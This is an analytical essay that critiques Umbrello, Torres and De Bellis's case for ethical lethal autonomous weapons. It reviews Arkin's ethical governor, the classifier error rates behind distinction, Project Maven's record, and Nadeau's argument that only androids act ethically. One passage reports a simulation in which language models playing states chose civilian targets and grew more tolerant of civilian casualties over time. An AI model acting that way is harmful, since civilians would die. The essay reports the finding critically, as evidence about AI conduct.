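# Could Lethal Autonomous Weapons Make War More Ethical? The Argument of Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis

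## The paper and what it claims

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The future of war*, ask whether lethal autonomous weapons could make armed conflict more ethical. Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon ("autonomous weapon" for short) selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. They answer yes, provided that engineers can build autonomous weapons that obey the laws of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, chiefly the Geneva and Hague conventions) and judge targets at least as well as people do. They argue that such weapons could then become the only ethical means of fighting, and that states should prohibit all other autonomous weapons. In their view, a blanket ban would be a mistake because it would also prohibit the weapons that meet these conditions.

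Steven Umbrello was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and, according to the byline of the follow-up article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Umbrello, 2019), a graduate student at the University of Turin. Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, was an affiliate scholar at the same institute and founding director of the Project for Future Human Flourishing. Angelo F. De Bellis, at the University of Edinburgh, worked on the ethics and design of AI. *AI & Society* received their manuscript on 17 December 2018, accepted it on 24 January 2019 and published it online on 6 February. The print version followed in 2020, in volume 35, pages 273–282. The accepted manuscript, *The Future of War* (Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis, 2019), had the blunter subtitle "The Ethical Potential of Leaving War to Lethal Autonomous Weapons", which is closer to the paper's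 argument than the published title, which is phrased as a question.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships. Once a sailor has switched it on, it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further commands, because the missile arrives too fast for a person to approve each shot. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on such weapons, sorts them by how much control a person has. With a person "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until someone acts. With a person "on the loop", the machine makes some decisions and a supervisor can step in. "Out of the loop" means that the machine selects and engages targets alone. The entry classes Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence as out of the loop because no supervisor can keep pace with them, even though someone could switch them off.

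Umbrello and colleagues call a weapon autonomous only if it is pre-programmed to function without human control or supervision. They add that the word implies nothing about consciousness. They write that the most advanced weapons at the time could identify targets unaided but left the final decision to use lethal force to people, so none was yet fully autonomous.

Governments disagree about the word just as much. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions. The US Department of Defense (2012) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (2016) both define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which includes some systems already in service. The British definition required a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction",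 a capability no existing system has. China's, from 2018, covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that kill regardless of conditions and targets. States have a reason to prefer such narrow definitions, because they can then renounce autonomous weapons and still build nearly any weapon they want.

Taddeo and Blanchard also object to treating autonomy as the absence of control. A machine that needs no intervention may still be under human control, for instance because a supervisor can override it. The UN's experts have moved towards the functional approach. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, characterised these weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage a target. The group's chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

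### Distinction and proportionality

Phalanx mostly shoots at missiles. A weapon that hunts people has to satisfy two rules that barely trouble a ship's gun.

Distinction is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Umbrello and colleagues quote, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who fires on a patrol from a barn loses that protection while firing, but lawyers still argue over whether a farmer who drives ammunition to the fighters loses it too. Umbrello and colleagues acknowledge that some civilians take part in fighting in ways that are not obvious, and that someone has to interpret what they are doing.

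Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An ammunition depot is a lawful target, but whether a commander may bomb it when twenty families live next door depends on how much military advantage its destruction would bring that day. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur whose 2013 report the paper relies on, wrote that the rule depends largely on subjective estimates of value and on context. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis quote the test correctly from Heyns, but their introduction describes proportionality as excusing unwanted deaths in order "to prevent further loss". The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, not against lives saved elsewhere, so a weapon programmed from the introduction would apply a different test from the legal one.

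### The campaign for a ban

When Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis submitted their manuscript, there was already an organised movement against autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the paper calls it the "Campaign to Ban Killer Robots") had 88 member organisations in 50 countries, according to its coordinator, Human Rights Watch (2019). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called the weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". In November 2018 the Campaign's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) listed 28 states that wanted a prohibition and about a dozen that did not support negotiating a treaty, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom. China was one of the 28, but it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production.

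States were discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Most of the states at the November 2018 meeting wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, but Russia blocked them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) that Russia also got the next year's talks cut from ten days to seven.

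Two days before the journal accepted the paper, Human Rights Watch published a poll that Ipsos had run for the campaign in 26 countries. Sixty-one percent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. When asked what worried them most, two-thirds of opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, and 54 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable.

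Umbrello and colleagues focus on two other objections, that cheap and expendable weapons would make states readier to fight and that machines cannot tell valid targets from invalid ones. They mention the moral line only in passing and address accountability only indirectly, by arguing that machines might be more responsible than people. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that the objection from human dignity, which holds that leaving the decision to kill to a machine wrongs the person killed, does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Umbrello and colleagues' argument depends on targeting becoming good enough, so it does not answer this objection.

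### Two assumptions and an exclusion

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis say that they do not advocate violence as a way to settle conflicts between states. They reason from the premises that wars will continue for decades and centuries, even though many forms of violence have declined over history, and that governments will not stop developing robotic weapons. No treaty prohibited or regulated autonomous weapons in 2019, and the authors name the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries pursuing them.

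Nothing since then has contradicted either assumption. In November 2026, states ended another week of talks in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The assumption that governments will build these weapons whatever anyone says is also awkward for Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis. They use it to make their subject urgent, and it makes a total ban look unrealistic. But if it is true, it is unclear why governments would respect a ban on the unethical weapons. Perhaps a selective ban is easier to accept because it leaves armies something to build, but they don't argue this.

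The authors describe their argument as a case for desirability and leave out feasibility. They grant that the technology of 2019 could not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, but they set that problem aside, along with the questions of what kind of AI should run such weapons and how to resolve the legal complications. This method is acceptable, since one can ask whether a cure would be worth having before anyone has found it. They do not keep to it strictly, because later in the paper they extrapolate from technical trends and call it reasonable to expect that robotic weapons will learn to make the distinction, possibly soon. Here they rely on the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects machines to do better than soldiers.

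Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis also write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first study to explore the potential merits of ethically programmed autonomous weapons. That is hard to accept, because Arkin had been making the case for such weapons for about a decade, and they quote him on it.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the failings of human soldiers. Fear, grief and anger lead people in combat to mistreat enemies and commit war crimes, and exhaustion worsens their aim. Some psychologists the authors cite also say that people tend to act first and make up their reasons afterwards. These failings are predictable in that they appear in every long war.

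An autonomous weapon could fight without tiring. It would have no stake in surviving the battle, no grudge against a particular people and no wish to get home quickly by foul means. Umbrello and colleagues infer that it would perform steadily under conditions that break people and would usually kill more humanely than human soldiers.

The comparison so far supports using machines for the jobs they do better, but it does not show that people must leave the battlefield. For that, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis rely on Joseph Nadeau's essay "Only Androids Can Be Ethical", which holds that human beings seldom act on reasons they had beforehand, whereas a suitably built machine always would. If only an agent that acts for reasons can act ethically, soldiers do not qualify as ethical agents, however well they behave. The "only" in the paper's conclusion depends on this premise, so a reader who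 rejects Nadeau's argument can accept all the points about fatigue and rage and still see no reason to remove human soldiers.

The conclusion then comes as two conditionals, and the authors call the argument "crucially conditional":

- If we can create technologies that distinguish combatants from noncombatants, we should program moral values into them.
- If we can program moral values into them, only these technologies count as ethical, and only they should fight.

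The two do not quite connect, because the first ends with something we *should* do and the second begins with something we *can* do. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that programming moral values into a weapon is possible, and good sensors would not establish it. The opening condition is also too weak, since it mentions only distinction. A machine might distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly but be unable to determine how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

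The rules that the authors later propose for an international framework fix some of this. Any weapon beyond human control must have agreed moral programming and always be able to make judgement calls at least as well as people can. "Judgement calls" is broad enough to include proportionality. Autonomous weapons that fail either condition would be illegal. The authors explicitly extend this exclusion to people, so human soldiers would have no place in organised war either.

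### What "ethical" means in the paper

The paper's claims depend on the meaning of an ethical lethal autonomous weapon (LAW), which Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis also call a "moral LAW". They explain in a footnote that they use "ethical" pragmatically throughout, to describe a LAW that functions in accordance with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are a state's own orders to its forces on when and how they may use force.

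Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis have a practical reason for asking only that the weapons follow the laws of war. Philosophers do not agree on a moral theory, and a treaty conference will not resolve their disagreement. The survey cited in the paper found that about 25 percent of philosophers are deontologists, who judge acts by duties and principles, 23 percent are consequentialists, who judge by results, and 18 percent are virtue ethicists, who judge by character. The laws of war already exist, and states have agreed to them. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis add that asking for more would make the weapons harder to program, and so tempt manufacturers to leave values out altogether.

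This is a sensible design target, and far better than waiting for philosophers to agree, but it weakens the argument more than Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis notice.

The laws of war govern how an army fights, not whether it should be fighting, so an ethical LAW could obey them perfectly in a war of conquest. The state that owns the weapon sets its rules of engagement, which can be strict or lax. If an ethical LAW obeys the laws of war by definition, then we learn nothing about any machine from the statement that ethical LAWs would obey them better than soldiers do. The factual question is then whether anyone can build such a weapon.

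The most serious problem for the main claim is that the pragmatic sense also applies to people. A soldier who keeps to the laws of war and the rules of engagement is ethical in the way the footnote describes. Machines can be the *only* ethical fighters only if "ethical" means something richer, such as acting freely and for reasons, which is how Nadeau uses the word. The paper's conclusion shifts to this richer sense when it suggests that moral LAWs could be the only entities capable of "genuinely ethical decisions" about who lives and dies, so the footnote does not support that suggestion.

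### How much the authors are claiming

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis state their thesis more strongly in the abstract than in the introduction. In the abstract, they write that ethical LAWs "should remove humans from war until a more formidable discovery is made". The published version kept this wording, as the abstract that Umbrello (2020) deposited at the University of Turin shows. In the introduction, they write that autonomous weapons *could* become the only ethical means of waging war, and they recommend moratoria on some types while states encourage others.

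Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis end with a much more modest proposal. They suggest adding a protocol to the CCW, whose five existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The new protocol would prohibit autonomous weapons that lack agreed moral programming or adequate targeting, but it would not remove soldiers from the battlefield. States that ignored the requirements would face international pressure and sanctions.

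Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis call their own ethical analysis "deeply reductive and essentialized." They say they simplified because the need was urgent, as states were already developing the weapons and had no design principles to work from. They say they offer some initial steps rather than a universal ethical design. They also concede that engineers build values into a weapon whether or not anyone writes them down, so a machine programmed with the laws of war would carry other, unstated values as well. They leave identifying those values to later research.

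These versions of the thesis require very different amounts of support. The protocol could be a good idea even if Nadeau is wrong about human reason and no machine ever replaces an infantry platoon. The claim in the abstract holds only if Nadeau is right and the targeting technology is developed.

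## Whether machines would kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do

Umbrello and colleagues get much of their confidence in machines from Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, so that fewer civilians die. He had survey evidence that soldiers' conduct sets a low standard.

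### How soldiers behave

Between late August and early October 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, and for the first time the Army included questions about battlefield ethics. The survey was anonymous, although mental health staff from the respondents' own units handed out the forms, according to Cooper, Newton and Yarvis in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*.

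About 10 percent of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants, and angry respondents were about twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought that troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Arkin reports that 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

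Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reported from the Pentagon briefing that the Army counted theft, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking as mistreatment. The survey's grim numbers therefore give no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a machine's. At the same briefing, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That may be true of torture, but one respondent in ten admitted to some form of mistreatment.

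Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in the horror of battle, even with training. A year later, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, reported that training had helped. Officers in an infantry brigade in Iraq led their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, built around clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers surveyed admitted damaging property needlessly, compared with 5.0 percent of 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

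The study had no control group, and soldiers who have just heard the right answers may simply repeat them. It is also one of very few, and *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* calls it a notable exception in a neglected field. But it suggests that a machine should have to do better than soldiers who have had the training, not the soldiers of 2006. The study also found that the best predictor of misconduct was how much intense combat a soldier had seen, which supports Arkin because sending a machine instead would spare the soldier that combat.

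### What a robot could do better

*Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who praised military robots in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Arkin turns this into an argument about protecting civilians. A soldier at a checkpoint may die if he waits to see whether a speeding car will stop. If a robot waits and the car doesn't stop, the army loses a robot. This is Arkin's best point, because it doesn't require the robot to see or reason better than the soldier.

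Arkin's other points require more from the technology. He expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes, to combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of interpreting new information to fit what one already believes. He thinks this habit contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. A robot in a mixed team could also report its human comrades' crimes, which might deter them. This benefit would be lost if robots replaced all human soldiers, as Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis want.

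Some of Arkin's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. He cites interviews with American soldiers of the Second World War in which only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure. Arkin presents it as a sign of how hard it is to make people fight. But if it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill helps keep wars from being worse, and a robot has no such reluctance unless someone programs it in.

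### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype to show how a weapon might obey the law. The "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It works in five steps:

1. The weapon's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification comes with a certainty score, which must pass a threshold that people set before the mission.
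3. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the laws of war and some from the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
4. If nothing prohibits the attack, the governor looks for a rule that requires it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the weapon holds fire.
5. A collateral-damage estimator searches through weapons and release points for the combination that best destroys the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the expected harm is acceptable for a target of that importance, the governor permits the attack. If no combination passes, it refuses.

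The laboratory tested this on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

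The design is more cautious than "shoot unless forbidden", because it requires a positive reason to fire. Its weakness is in the second step, where the designers assumed that the weapon could already identify its targets accurately. If the sensors label a wedding party as enemy troops with high certainty, every later step can run as intended and the weapon will still kill the guests. Arkin acknowledges this problem, and his list of "daunting problems" includes software that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people can.

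Umbrello and colleagues add their points about fatigue and made-up reasons to Arkin's case. They also write that computerised weapons already hit targets far more accurately than people, and infer that such weapons are "thus" more ethical. Their sources include reports on Iron Dome and on Russia's Arena, which protects tanks from incoming missiles. These systems are very good at hitting things that are obviously targets. Better aim reduces stray shots, but an accurate weapon can still kill a civilian wrongly selected as a target. Made-up reasons make soldiers' testimony less reliable, but they don't show how often the shooting was unlawful.

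### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 10 of whom are combatants. A classifier, which is software that sorts what its sensors detect into categories, correctly identifies 99 percent of each group. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 combatants, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 990 civilians, which is 9.9 people. So half of the people it flags are civilians, even though its overall accuracy is 99 percent.

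The result depends on what share of the people are combatants. If 500 of the 1,000 were combatants, the same classifier would flag 495 of them and only 5 civilians. A weapon that works very well against an army in the field could therefore be disastrous in a town where a few insurgents live among civilians.

By the same calculation, a soldier who was right 95 percent of the time about each group would pick out about 50 civilians along with 9 or 10 combatants, so the machine would be a large improvement. It would pass the test that Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis set, judging at least as well as people. But it would still fall short of the law, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a fifty-fifty chance that the person is a civilian leaves plenty of doubt.

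Engineers can require more certainty before the weapon fires, but it will then miss more combatants. Arkin's point about self-preservation helps here, since a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can let a doubtful target go. A second check also helps, but only if it doesn't repeat the first mistake. For example, a man's rake may look like a rifle in images from two different cameras.

The classifier has to detect participation in hostilities, which may not be visible. Civilians lose their protection when they take a "direct part in hostilities", which, according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), means specific involvement in hostile acts, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. Software can learn to recognise a rifle, but it could still mistake a shepherd carrying one for a fighter and miss a man directing an ambush by phone.

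Proportionality is harder still. Questions of distinction usually have a correct answer, so engineers can label examples and count mistakes. But nobody can label thousands of past attacks "proportionate" or "excessive" in a way that all sides would accept, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage also depends on plans that a weapon's sensors cannot detect, so destroying a bridge may matter more because an enemy brigade will cross it tomorrow.

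Arkin's laboratory used a table to assess proportionality. It rated military necessity from 1 to 5 and collateral damage from none to high. A level-2 target justified low damage, and a level-5 target justified even high damage. The designers called these values purely hypothetical. In a real war, someone at headquarters would have to fill in the table and rate each target, so the weapon would apply a human judgement about proportionality. That may be the right division of labour, but the weapon would repeat any mistakes in that judgement.

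### What current systems show

Much of the recent evidence concerns AI that recommends targets rather than weapons that attack on their own. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists such decision support as a separate military use of AI, while noting that autonomy is a matter of degree. A person still orders the strike in these cases, so the record of decision support cannot establish how an autonomous weapon would perform, though both may depend on the same image recognition.

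The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software detects people and vehicles in drone footage. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that two of the men inside died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were labourers going home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. By his account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

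The US military also introduced Maven in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found that such harm then increased, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. Shabibi's version for *The Intercept*, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting either. This does not prove that the software caused the extra deaths. Washington had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still secret. But these findings do not support citing Maven as proof that AI makes war more humane.

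Human review of targets can also become cursory. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2025, cite an account of Maven users approving up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person who approves whatever appears on the screen adds little to the machine's assessment, so a decision-support system can differ little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

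Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested choices instead of recognition. Three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, played states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models became more tolerant of civilian deaths as the crises went on, though they were not tired, frightened or angry: the average on Drinkall's scale of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them.

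These are older models that nobody had adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how specialised systems would behave. Newer models may well do better. But the test does count against the idea that a machine will be steady simply because it has no emotions.

### Programming only the law

Umbrello and colleagues hope to avoid disputes about moral theory by programming only the laws of war and the rules of engagement. But proportionality is one of those laws, and they note that its "estimates of value" depend on some moral decision-making structure. Whoever fills in a table like Arkin's has to decide how many civilian deaths a given target justifies, and that decision raises the same disputes.

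Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, makes two criticisms of the proposal. One is that it treats a weapon as ethically neutral until someone adds rules, even though Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis call it misguided to see technology as value-neutral. This criticism fits their labels, which divide weapons into "moral" and "non-moral" according to their programming, but it is less fair to their considered view, given their concession about unstated values.

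She calls her other criticism "minor", but it weakens the argument more. Turning law into software means choosing sensors, setting thresholds and deciding which errors to tolerate, and each choice affects who dies. Her civilian example is the virtual background in Zoom video calls. The contrast threshold its designers chose sometimes made dark-skinned users vanish into the background, though no one had written a rule against them. A targeting system could fail in the same way even if it stored the Geneva Conventions without error.

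She also draws on a study of F-16 pilots by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. The pilots rely on their superiors to have validated the target, on a computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on a guidance system to deliver it. Much of the legal work is therefore done before the aircraft arrives, so programming a weapon to follow the law cannot make up for a bad target list.

Umbrello had already moved some way towards this position. In his own 2019 follow-up, he calls the philosophical arguments for autonomous weapons "prima facie insufficient" and turns to value sensitive design. Designers using this method identify the values of the people a technology affects, study how people will use it, examine whether it can support those values, and translate them into technical requirements from the start. Umbrello gives proportionality as an example of a value that needs translating, but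 he does not translate it. He also still holds that the laws of war and rules of engagement are "more than sufficient" to govern conduct on the battlefield.

The method suits the problem better than a set of rules alone, because it makes thresholds and sensors part of the ethical question. But Umbrello wants designers to consult "primarily military stakeholders", which is an odd gap because value sensitive design also covers indirect stakeholders, the people a technology affects although they never use it. For a weapon, these surely include the civilians it could harm. Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that leaving society out also makes the method less likely to increase public acceptance of autonomous weapons, as Umbrello hopes it will. The method is also unproven here, since she found no published case of anyone taking an autonomous system through the whole process. Secrecy would make completing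 that process even harder for a weapon.

### Killing without passion

The argument so far assumes that unlawful killing comes mainly from fear, rage and error. Renic and Schwarz object that dispassionate, systematic killing has also produced atrocities. The officials who organised the Nazi death camps did not need to be frightened or exhausted, and calm, procedure and efficiency made them more dangerous. Arkin's paper gives this objection some support. It reproduces a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, strategic usefulness and the removal of those who might fight later, which are matters of policy more than emotion. Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection if the people who write the orders think that way.

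The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller takes the opposite view in a 2023 article. He argues that people are so prone to biases such as overconfidence and confirmation bias that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the laws of war. In his view, training does little to correct these biases in complex situations. He adds that an objection on principle would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. He also thinks that some central tasks of distinction, such as identifying combatants and recognising surrender, require little more than object recognition.

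Schwarz and Renic answered in 2025 that Heller compares real people with imaginary machines. They traced two of his figures for machine accuracy to their sources. The figure of 94.78 percent came from a company's own material on object recognition, and "nearly 95%" came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Even if a machine were that accurate for both combatants and civilians, more than eight in ten of the people it flagged in the town of 1,000 would be civilians. Schwarz and Renic add that battlefield data are often incomplete or wrong, that an enemy will try to deceive the sensors, and that violent behaviour is hard for software to recognise.

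The evidence supports them more than Heller. They go too far when they call the belief that machines will one day outperform soldiers "an article of faith", since they also admit that better data and hardware will solve some of these problems, and image recognition has a long record of improving. Their example of operators clicking through 80 targets an hour also partly supports Heller, who warns that keeping a person nominally in charge does not solve the problem. But better recognition would not answer their historical objection. A government that wants to kill a category of people needs many others to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse, stall or warn the victims. Even with perfect target recognition, an autonomous weapon would do none of these things unless its owner had programmed it to.

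## Whether machines could be responsible for what they do

A soldier deserves credit for refusing an unlawful order and blame for carrying one out, but nobody thinks a landmine deserves either. Umbrello and colleagues argue that a suitably built machine could deserve credit and blame, and that people mostly do not. They base this argument on Joseph Nadeau's 2006 essay "Only Androids Can Be Ethical" and adopt its thesis about human reasoning.

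### Nadeau's argument

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis set the argument out in five lines. In slightly plainer words:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it acts with free will.
2. An action is free only if the agent had one or more reasons for it beforehand ("antecedent reasons").
3. People do not act on antecedent reasons, except in rare and limited circumstances.
4. A robot built on a theorem prover, a neural network or both does act on antecedent reasons.
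5. Therefore only androids, and not people, can act ethically.

A theorem prover is software that uses logic to derive conclusions from stated premises. Given the premises that a vehicle is an enemy tank and that the rules permit attacks on enemy tanks, it derives that an attack is permitted, and an engineer can read the derivation. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as a list of reasons.

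Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis contrast the tank-hunting robot, which has its reason for firing before it shoots, with a sentry who fires at a noise and later sincerely explains that he saw a rifle.

### Having reasons and being free

The idea that responsibility requires free will is close to common sense. We don't blame a sleepwalker, for example, for breaking a vase. But philosophers have never agreed on what free will is, and Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, drops the requirement. Culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices much as programmers shape a robot's, so requiring complete freedom might disqualify everyone. Sullins asks instead whether a robot acts without anyone's direct control, whether we can make sense of its behaviour only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and whether it behaves as though it had duties to others. A robot nurse might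 one day pass these tests. Human nurses already do, so Nadeau can't use them to count machines as responsible while excluding people.

It is also plausible that a free action needs a reason, because this separates actions from twitches and coin tosses. But the words "only if" make reasons necessary for freedom, not sufficient. Even if the machine has antecedent reasons, the five lines do not establish that it is free.

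Nadeau's own version may escape this objection. According to Sullins's summary of the essay, Nadeau counts an action as free if and only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it. Having such reasons would then be enough to make a machine's action free. But a tax program that works out from the rules that somebody owes £300 has derived its answer as thoroughly as any theorem prover could, so by this standard it would also be free, and to blame if the sum was wrong.

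Sullins also describes an experiment by Selmer Bringsjord, who denies that robots can ever be moral agents. In it, a program determines whether a robot called PERI holds on to a globe, which represents doing right, or drops it, which represents doing wrong. Bringsjord could make PERI unpredictable by adding a random element, but a random drop would be no freer than a programmed one. Sullins replies that upbringing programs people as well. That is a fair reply, but it treats people and machines alike, and Nadeau's argument requires machines to be freer than people.

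Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, casts doubt on the common assumption that a moral agent must be conscious. If that assumption is wrong, a machine's lack of consciousness would not by itself rule out moral agency. But Semler still treats other capacities as necessary, including having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons, and a program can derive "attack permitted" from two premises without either.

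Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis use "autonomous" only in a thin sense, which does not presuppose the kind of autonomy that people have. This doesn't contradict Nadeau, since a weapon might be autonomous in this sense and also free. But its freedom would have to come from the antecedent reasons alone, and they are not enough to make it free.

### How often people act for reasons

Research on rationalisation, the habit of making up reasons after acting, makes the claim about people less absurd than it sounds. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. A soldier could likewise be sincere but wrong about why he fired.

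The experiment is good evidence that people misjudge why they acted, but much weaker evidence that they had no reasons beforehand. The shoppers had a reason, since they were trying to pick the best pair. Position could decide their choice because they had no other basis for choosing between the stockings.

Many decisions to kill in war are made slowly. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) lists what a fighter pilot's briefing may contain: a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, aim points and the weather forecast. In such an attack, people have written down their reasons before the pilot takes off. Even a split-second decision can follow from earlier reasoning, if an instructor has drilled a soldier for months in what surrender looks like.

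Besides, people who rarely reason logically are still capable of it. Nadeau's thesis, in the wording that Umbrello and colleagues adopt, is that people cannot reason logically "except in very limited situations", and that exception defeats the conclusion that *only* androids can act ethically. Sullins argues similarly in an endnote that anyone trained in logic has a theorem prover "of sorts" in the mind, so at least some people are moral agents even by Nadeau's standard. At most, the premise would support the claim that androids act on reasons more often than people do.

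The claim that machines act on reasons is easiest to defend for theorem provers. An engineer can inspect the reasons behind the decisions of Arkin's ethical governor, which checks a proposed attack against a list of rules before permitting it. But a weapon would probably need a neural network to tell a fighter from a farmer. Umbrello and colleagues say that such a network also acts on reasons embedded in its programming, whether or not anyone can determine them.

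Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis don't apply the same generous standard to people. A brain is also a network whose owner can't read its workings. If unreadable states inside a network count as antecedent reasons, people have plenty of them, and the claim that people rarely act on reasons is false. If reasons have to be explicit and logical, neural networks don't act on them. The argument needs a definition of "reason" under which neural networks act on reasons and people rarely do, and the paper doesn't offer one. Sullins's summary mentions only theorem provers, so Nadeau may have been stricter than Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis suggest.

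### Responsible agents can commit crimes

The word "ethically" appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises, which concern freedom and responsibility. To link the premises to the conclusion, the argument also needs to assume that only a responsible agent can act ethically, which many philosophers would accept. But responsible agents can also act badly, as murderers do. If acting ethically requires the freedom to act well or badly, then a machine that can act ethically can also commit a war crime.

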